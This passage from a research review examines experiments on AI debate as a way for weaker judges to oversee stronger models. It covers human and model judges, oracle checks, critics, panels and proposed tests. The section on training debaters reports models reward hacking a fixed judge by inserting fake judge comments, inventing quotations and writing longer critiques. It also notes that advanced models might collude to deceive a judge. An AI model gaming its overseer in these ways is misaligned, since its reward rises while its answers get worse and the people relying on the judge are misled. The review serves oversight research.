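There is little evidence on how human judges cope as a debate gets longer. In Michael and colleagues' study, the judge chose the number of rounds, so a difference in accuracy between short and long debates could reflect how hard the questions were. The study's error analysis is more useful. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could reply. In another 8%, the judge changed their mind and stopped before the other side could respond.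 Requiring one more round in those cases would be an easy fix, though these percentages come from only about two dozen mistakes.

Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds only with model judges. The weakest judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became clearly less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate through six. They tested statement length with human judges, comparing arguments of 80–110 words with arguments of 300–350 words in a preliminary experiment with 578 judgements. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% across all their experiments with fixed GPT-4 debate transcripts, but those experiments also differed in questions, prompts and models, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of length. Of the judges, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 44% said more than three rounds would have been useful.

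Judges miss things even in debates this short. Michael and colleagues blamed inattention, meaning that the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, for 38% of the mistakes in debates. Khan and colleagues blamed it for 25%. Multiplying these shares by the error rates shows that inattention contributed to a wrong verdict in about 6% of all debates in the first study and 3% in the second. These judges had about 1,000 words to read, so it would be optimistic to expect a lower rate with 100,000.

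Combining several judges' answers can make up for some of this. Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgements of the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, and accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Six judges with fully independent errors would reach 98.6% by simple majority, with ties broken at random. The judges' errors were therefore not too strongly shared for repetition to work, probably in part because the judges had no prior opinions about the plots of obscure science-fiction stories.

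### Judges who already have an opinion

Studies since 2025 have moved to questions on which judges may start out wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Across 448 debate sessions, both groups judged more accurately than with a single consultant, and the gain was larger for people with mainstream views. When the consultant argued against the judge's initial belief, average accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, and among mainstream judges it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

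*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 507 people without expertise in the subject each judged one case. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and this time there was no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate was at most 600 words long. Judges chose between two statements before the debate and again after it.

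Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) but didn't really change with a consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues present this as support for debate with human judges. The direction is encouraging, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. The experimenters had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, and the debate group began below chance. If a useless debate had left everyone in that group guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. With a group that small, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the final 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance.

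The same paper tested whether a debate on one question improved answers to a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so there is no statistical support yet for the claim that the benefit carries over. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among language models used as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

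These results are much less impressive than the 88% for science-fiction stories. It is hard to say why, because the two kinds of study differ in many ways. The later judges had beliefs to overcome and read fewer words, and the debaters had no text to take certified quotations from. My best guess is the lack of quotations, because the earlier judges relied on them so heavily, but no study with human judges has removed only the quotations.

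A further experiment, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), controls attention more tightly. Participants had to identify which side was accusing the real culprit in a story. They read the debate one turn at a time and couldn't move on until a minimum time had passed and they had marked the turn as read. The experimenters excluded 31 of 400 people for reading faster than 400 words a minute or failing a comprehension check. They asked about bias only after the verdict, so that the question wouldn't put judges on their guard. These controls make it harder to blame wrong verdicts on skipped text than in the earlier studies.

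### What the experiments varied, and memory

The table lists what each study gave its judges and what it changed between groups.

| Study | What the judge had to work with | What the study varied |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | The story for 90 seconds, with two arguments and their quotations | Whether judges saw quotations and arguments; the time limit, in pilots |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The story for up to five minutes, with arguments and rebuttals | Whether judges saw arguments; the reward for abstaining |
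| Michael and colleagues | About 1,000 words of debate, with no time limit | One advocate or two; human or model debaters |
| Khan and colleagues | Up to 900 words of debate | One advocate or two; whether judges could ask questions |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Arguments about COVID-19 claims | One advocate or two; the judge's prior beliefs |
| Carro and colleagues | Up to 600 words of debate | One advocate or two; the related question asked afterwards; single judges or groups |

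None of these experiments varied memory alone. Michael and colleagues even gave their judges a memory aid, a panel listing every quotation so far in story order. In the theorems' terms, their judges lacked only direct access to the question's source material. They could read the whole transcript, so they weren't one-pass judges. They weren't look-up judges either, because the debaters decided which parts of the story the judges saw.

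Testing memory would take a different experiment. Everyone would judge the same debates, written so that something said early decides a dispute near the end. One group would keep the full text on screen. A second group would see each statement disappear after reading it. A third would also lose the statements but could take notes. The gap between the first two groups would measure how much forgetting hurts their judgments, and comparing the third with the second would show how much taking notes helps. Jurors listening to testimony are much like the second or third group, depending on whether the court lets them take notes.

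Even without that experiment, we can tell which protocols a person couldn't follow unaided. Psychologists commonly estimate that people can keep about four separate items in mind when they can't rehearse or group them. An item might be a digit or a familiar phrase, so the estimate doesn't convert neatly into bits. A judge could manage the debate about counting primes if the numbers were small, since it requires holding only three numbers at a time. The cell-by-cell debate about a million-by-million grid is too much, because the judge has to keep updating two six-digit numbers and several symbols.

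The fingerprint protocol is harder for a human judge. For a formula of a million symbols, the judge has to remember roughly 310 bits, or about 93 decimal digits, and multiply and divide 16-digit numbers after every statement. The memory counts as logarithmic and the task would be trivial for a computer, but a person would need at least pen and paper, and realistically a trusted calculator.

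## Experiments with language-model judges

In theory, a judge can settle a debate by checking very little if a debater tells it where to look. In a small experiment published online in 2026, language-model judges had to choose for themselves what to check, and allowing them a few checks made their verdicts worse.

### A few questions to an oracle

The debates were about three invented continents, and Claude Opus 4.6 had written a page-long description of each. Each of the 106 questions had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economic position relative to another's. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers, making three statements each. The experimenter ran three debates on every question, 318 in all, and chose at random who spoke first.

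The judge read the whole debate but never saw the description. It could put a few questions to an oracle, another copy of the 70B model that had the description. The judge could only ask whether the text supported a particular assertion, and the oracle had to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Judge | No questions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
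| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% (39 debates) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

The 70B judge made 6 wrong verdicts with no questions and 28 with one, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Most of the other differences are small. The 8B judge went from 59 wrong verdicts to 68 with one question, which is well within the margin of error, and its rise to 83 with two questions is only just outside it. The perfect score with twenty questions isn't strong evidence, because a judge that was wrong 5.3% of the time would still get all 39 debates right about 12% of the time.

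The experimenter looked at debates that a judge got right without asking questions but wrong after asking some, and found two kinds of mistake. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle answered "no". For instance, the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text reported the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". In about 80% of the 8B judge's cases, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and concluded that this debater was right.

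A better oracle would fix many of the 70B judge's mistakes, though search tools and human fact-checkers are sometimes wrong too. If an oracle wrongly denied 5% of true statements (an invented figure), a judge who checked five true statements per debate would get at least one false denial in 23% of debates. The 8B judge's typical mistake is harder to fix, because the oracle had answered correctly.

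### Letting a debater point

In cross-examination of a circuit, the refuter chooses which gate to check, and the rules determine what the result means. In the oracle experiment, the judge had to choose the question and work out what the answer implied for the debate. Neither debater could say which check would expose the other.

An honest debater would probably have chosen better what to check, because it had read the description and knew which of its opponent's claims the text contradicted. It also had no reason to waste a check on a true but irrelevant statement. A dishonest debater would waste checks if it could, so the rules would also have to give speakers no credit when a check confirms a true statement they made. The experiment didn't test this arrangement.

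Pointing works best when a false answer must contain a checkable false statement. In the debate about the blockade, the honest side argued that the country had developed its own iron industry, whose output overtook its earlier bronze output. The dishonest side conceded this but said the argument was misleading because it ignored the cost of switching. The oracle could confirm every fact in that exchange without settling who was right. This kind of dispute can't arise over a circuit, because its gates completely determine the output.

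### Seeing the source

Most earlier experiments with model judges also hid the source text. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, the debates were about stories, and the judge saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by comparing tasks with and without a hidden text. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and judges from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5, all weak by current standards.

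When the debaters had an article that the judges couldn't see, judges did better with a debate than with the question alone. But they did better still when they could read the article themselves. On mathematics, coding, logic and science questions with nothing hidden, debate gave judges a small advantage or none. Much of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments therefore probably came from the debaters finding the relevant passages. Finding passages is useful to a judge with little time to read, but these results don't show that debate helps a judge follow reasoning that would otherwise be too hard.

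Debate beat consultancy on every task, though consultancy is easy to beat when the lone adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the adviser could instead choose its own answer, judges found it equally convincing whether it chose correctly or not. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice but slightly less likely to accept a correct one.

### Whether the judge checks the critic

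Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid nothing from the judge. They used 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a model has to work out the rule behind some example grids. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also saw proposers defend their solutions without a critic.

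The study scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify correct solutions and how well they identify incorrect ones. It also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had done their own check instead of relying on what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
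| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often repeated the critic's opinion without testing it. Five pairings are too few to show which of these two conditions matters more. The first gain in the table also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, since a simpler prompt reduced it to 7.3 points.

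The drop in checking seems to have come from showing the judges a stated opinion, whatever its length, rather than from the extra text. When the debaters made only their opening statements, so that the judge had less to read, the gpt-oss judge checked in just 16% of its correct verdicts and the small Qwen judge in 25%. This is a serious problem for a protocol that relies on one check by the judge, because a judge who skips that check can rely only on the debaters' confidence.

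The critic in this study did not have to oppose the proposer, and both could win, unlike in the zero-sum game of the PSPACE theorem. The critic therefore had no incentive to mislead anyone. Elasky and colleagues' result is still useful because it shows that some weak judges can use an independent second opinion.

### Training debaters against a weak judge

Debaters learn to exploit a judge when its verdicts are their reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward, to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. They kept the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed during training.

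In the version without a critic, the model soon found ways to win with wrong answers, for instance by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. Around 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell.

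In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and the votes set the rewards. For example, if six votes favoured the solution, its writer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from a checker with the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

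One test in these studies comes closest to reducing the judge's working memory. The experimenters switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. It could still see the whole exchange but had almost no room to work things out. This judge became exploitable much faster than the normal one. A critic helped, and a rebuttal by the solution's writer helped further, raising accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with a critic alone.

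That is encouraging for the idea that debaters can do some of a limited judge's work, but the arguments themselves were much less encouraging. Critics facing the weakened judge routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that its writer had misread the question. Writers responded with capital letters and accusations. Software could catch invented quotations by comparing them with the solution, which would add almost no work for the judge, but Kenton and colleagues don't report trying this.

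The judge in this experiment also had a harder job than the judge in a cross-examination. It had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a bad step can still reach the right answer, so even after a critic found a real flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. In the circuit protocol, the honest prover's computation contains no errors, so a single confirmed error settles the dispute. A designer could restore this rule by rewarding only solutions in which every step is valid, but a correct answer with one careless mistake would then lose.

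### More rounds

Four studies with model judges varied the number of rounds, with mixed results:

| Study | Result of adding rounds |
|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Little effect |
| Elasky and colleagues | No measurable effect from rebuttals |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | No benefit for the normal judge, but a clear one for the weakened judge |
| Arcadia Alignment | Rebuttals helped on code and puzzles and did harm on formal proofs |

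In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training instead of carrying it out. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then had the debaters pick the statements that the judge scored highest. This took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question, so the main results cover only 28 questions. On programming problems, picking the solution that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further.

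More rounds also mean more text, which could explain the gain by itself. The group therefore let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal took up. Debate still did better on code and puzzles, but the extra thinking worked better on proofs in the formal language Lean. This controls for how much text the debaters produce, but it doesn't show how reading more text affects the judge.

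The debaters in this experiment had no private scratchpad, so a critic often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before arriving at a real one. By then it had made so many false claims that the judge was likely to distrust it. Giving critics a private scratchpad should help, and the judge would not have to read the claims they withdraw.

None of the four studies tested the kind of rounds that give debate its power in theory. Every round in the argument about counting primes halves the range in dispute, but a rebuttal in a free-form debate may narrow the dispute or just repeat one side's case. In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic researchers describe deliberately choosing free-form debate, in which the judge evaluated the whole transcript and didn't have to focus on a single point. They expected this to make debate less fragile, but also expected that some questions would take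 an extreme amount of work to resolve and that others might be impossible.

### Long statements and the last word

Length limits were essential when debaters learned from the judge's verdicts. In early runs of the 2026 training study, which had no cap on critiques, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long criticism. A cap of up to 150 words stopped this, but critics became more aggressive at 150 words, and a cap leaves them little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict what they can say.

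This gives some support to the 2018 debate proposal's call for short statements, although the problem here was an ordinary language model winning by being wordy, not a highly capable one manipulating a person.

Judges can also favour whoever speaks last. Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this from model judges. They had both debaters write each round at the same time, and they showed every debate in both argument orders, which turned 100 debates into 200. Elasky and colleagues also used simultaneous statements.

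When debaters speak simultaneously, they can't answer claims made in the same round, and claims in the last round go unanswered. In the formula game, the order of play can also change the right answer, as the earlier example showed. A protocol based on the PSPACE theorem therefore can't merge the two turns, and would need another way to deal with a bias towards the last speaker.

### Six hundred words can be too many

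The study by Carro and colleagues used debates of at most 600 words and tested several model judges besides GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 92.9% to 96.0% and GPT-4o's fell from 86.4% to 84.9%, but both changes could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely changed.

The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% without the debate to 47.5% with it, about what guessing between the two options would give. This happened even though the debate's 600 words fit easily in any modern context window. Apparently the model had some knowledge of the subject, and the debaters' arguments moved it away from right answers.

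This fits a broader pattern in which more capable judges get more from debate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured debates on TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions. Judges did better as their general capability rose, but the debaters' success didn't depend on their own capability. The study assumed that the debaters really oppose each other and warns that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

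Carro's group also told models to hold a false belief about the topic before judging. Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures may not show how stubbornly a person would hold a real false belief, because a model that ignores a debate may simply be following its instructions.

### Panels of models

Pooling the verdicts of several models has helped much less than pooling the verdicts of several people. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, formed all ten three-judge panels from its five best models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%. *SLMJury* presents this as evidence that the models' errors are highly correlated.

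Having the judges discuss the answer didn't help either. The best discussion in that study reached 87.04%, below the score of the model it used when that model judged alone. Carro and colleagues found that three copies of Sonnet 4, prompted with different beliefs, tended to conform. After the debate, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the majority. Minority judges who were right changed their answers more often than those who were wrong. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

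Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges drawn from five models and playing different characters, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. A designer who can pay for seven verdicts should therefore probably use different models before adding copies of the same one, although even the judges in the mixed panels started with implanted beliefs.

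### Debates that fill the window

In these studies, the debates were short, and the judge normally had the complete debate in its context window. We therefore can't infer from the results how often a model judge would overlook an early statement in a book-length debate.

Small models exceeded their context windows in two of the experiments. The 8B judge in the oracle experiment did so when it tried to ask many questions, because each question and answer added to the text it had to keep. In *SLMJury*, discussions among three judges overran the window in three set-ups, and the experimenters had to cut the number of tokens allowed from 8,192 to 4,096. Even a judge that looks things up has to store what it finds. It could drop each result after using it, but only if the protocol makes clear what it no longer needs.

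How accurately a model uses the text in its context window depends on the task, and we can't infer it from the window's advertised size. In a common kind of test, the model has to find a sentence hidden in a long document. A debate judge may have a harder task, such as noticing that statement 900 contradicts statement 12 when nobody has pointed to either. A model could pass the first test at a million tokens and fail the second at a tenth of that length.

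The refuter can turn the harder task into the easier one by naming both statements. Software can then retrieve the two short passages, and the judge only needs to compare them. So a protocol with pointing should work with a judge that uses long texts badly, as long as the refuter doesn't have the same weakness. If both are copies of one model, they probably share it, and the refuter would miss the contradiction too.

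Testing this with existing models wouldn't be hard. Experimenters could take debates decided by one early statement, add genuine but irrelevant exchanges until the transcript is ten or a hundred times longer, and vary where the decisive statement appears. Some judges would get the full transcript, some a search tool, some only notes they had written while reading, and some the refuter's page references. If accuracy fell only for the judges with notes, the problem would be deciding what to write down. If it fell for everyone except the judges with page references, the problem would be knowing where to look.

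### Testing the logarithmic bound

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' query theorem predicts logarithmic scaling. They list whether debates between real language models show this scaling as an open problem, and nobody seems to have published a test. The oracle experiment varied the number of checks, but every description was about a page long, so it can't show how the number of checks needed grows with the length of the text.

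A proper test would ask the same kind of question about texts of very different lengths. In cross-examination, going from a thousand written-out steps to a million lengthens the address of the disputed step from 10 bits to 20, but the judge still opens only three places in the text. Software can handle the address, so in practice the judge should be about as accurate on the longer text as on the shorter one.

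If accuracy fell, the cause could be the refuter as well as the judge, since a real refuter may fail to find the error among a million steps. Experimenters should therefore record separately how often the refuter points to a real error and how often the judge recognises a real error when shown one. If the refuter succeeds 70% of the time and the judge 99%, a better judge would hardly help, and the experimenters should work on the debaters.
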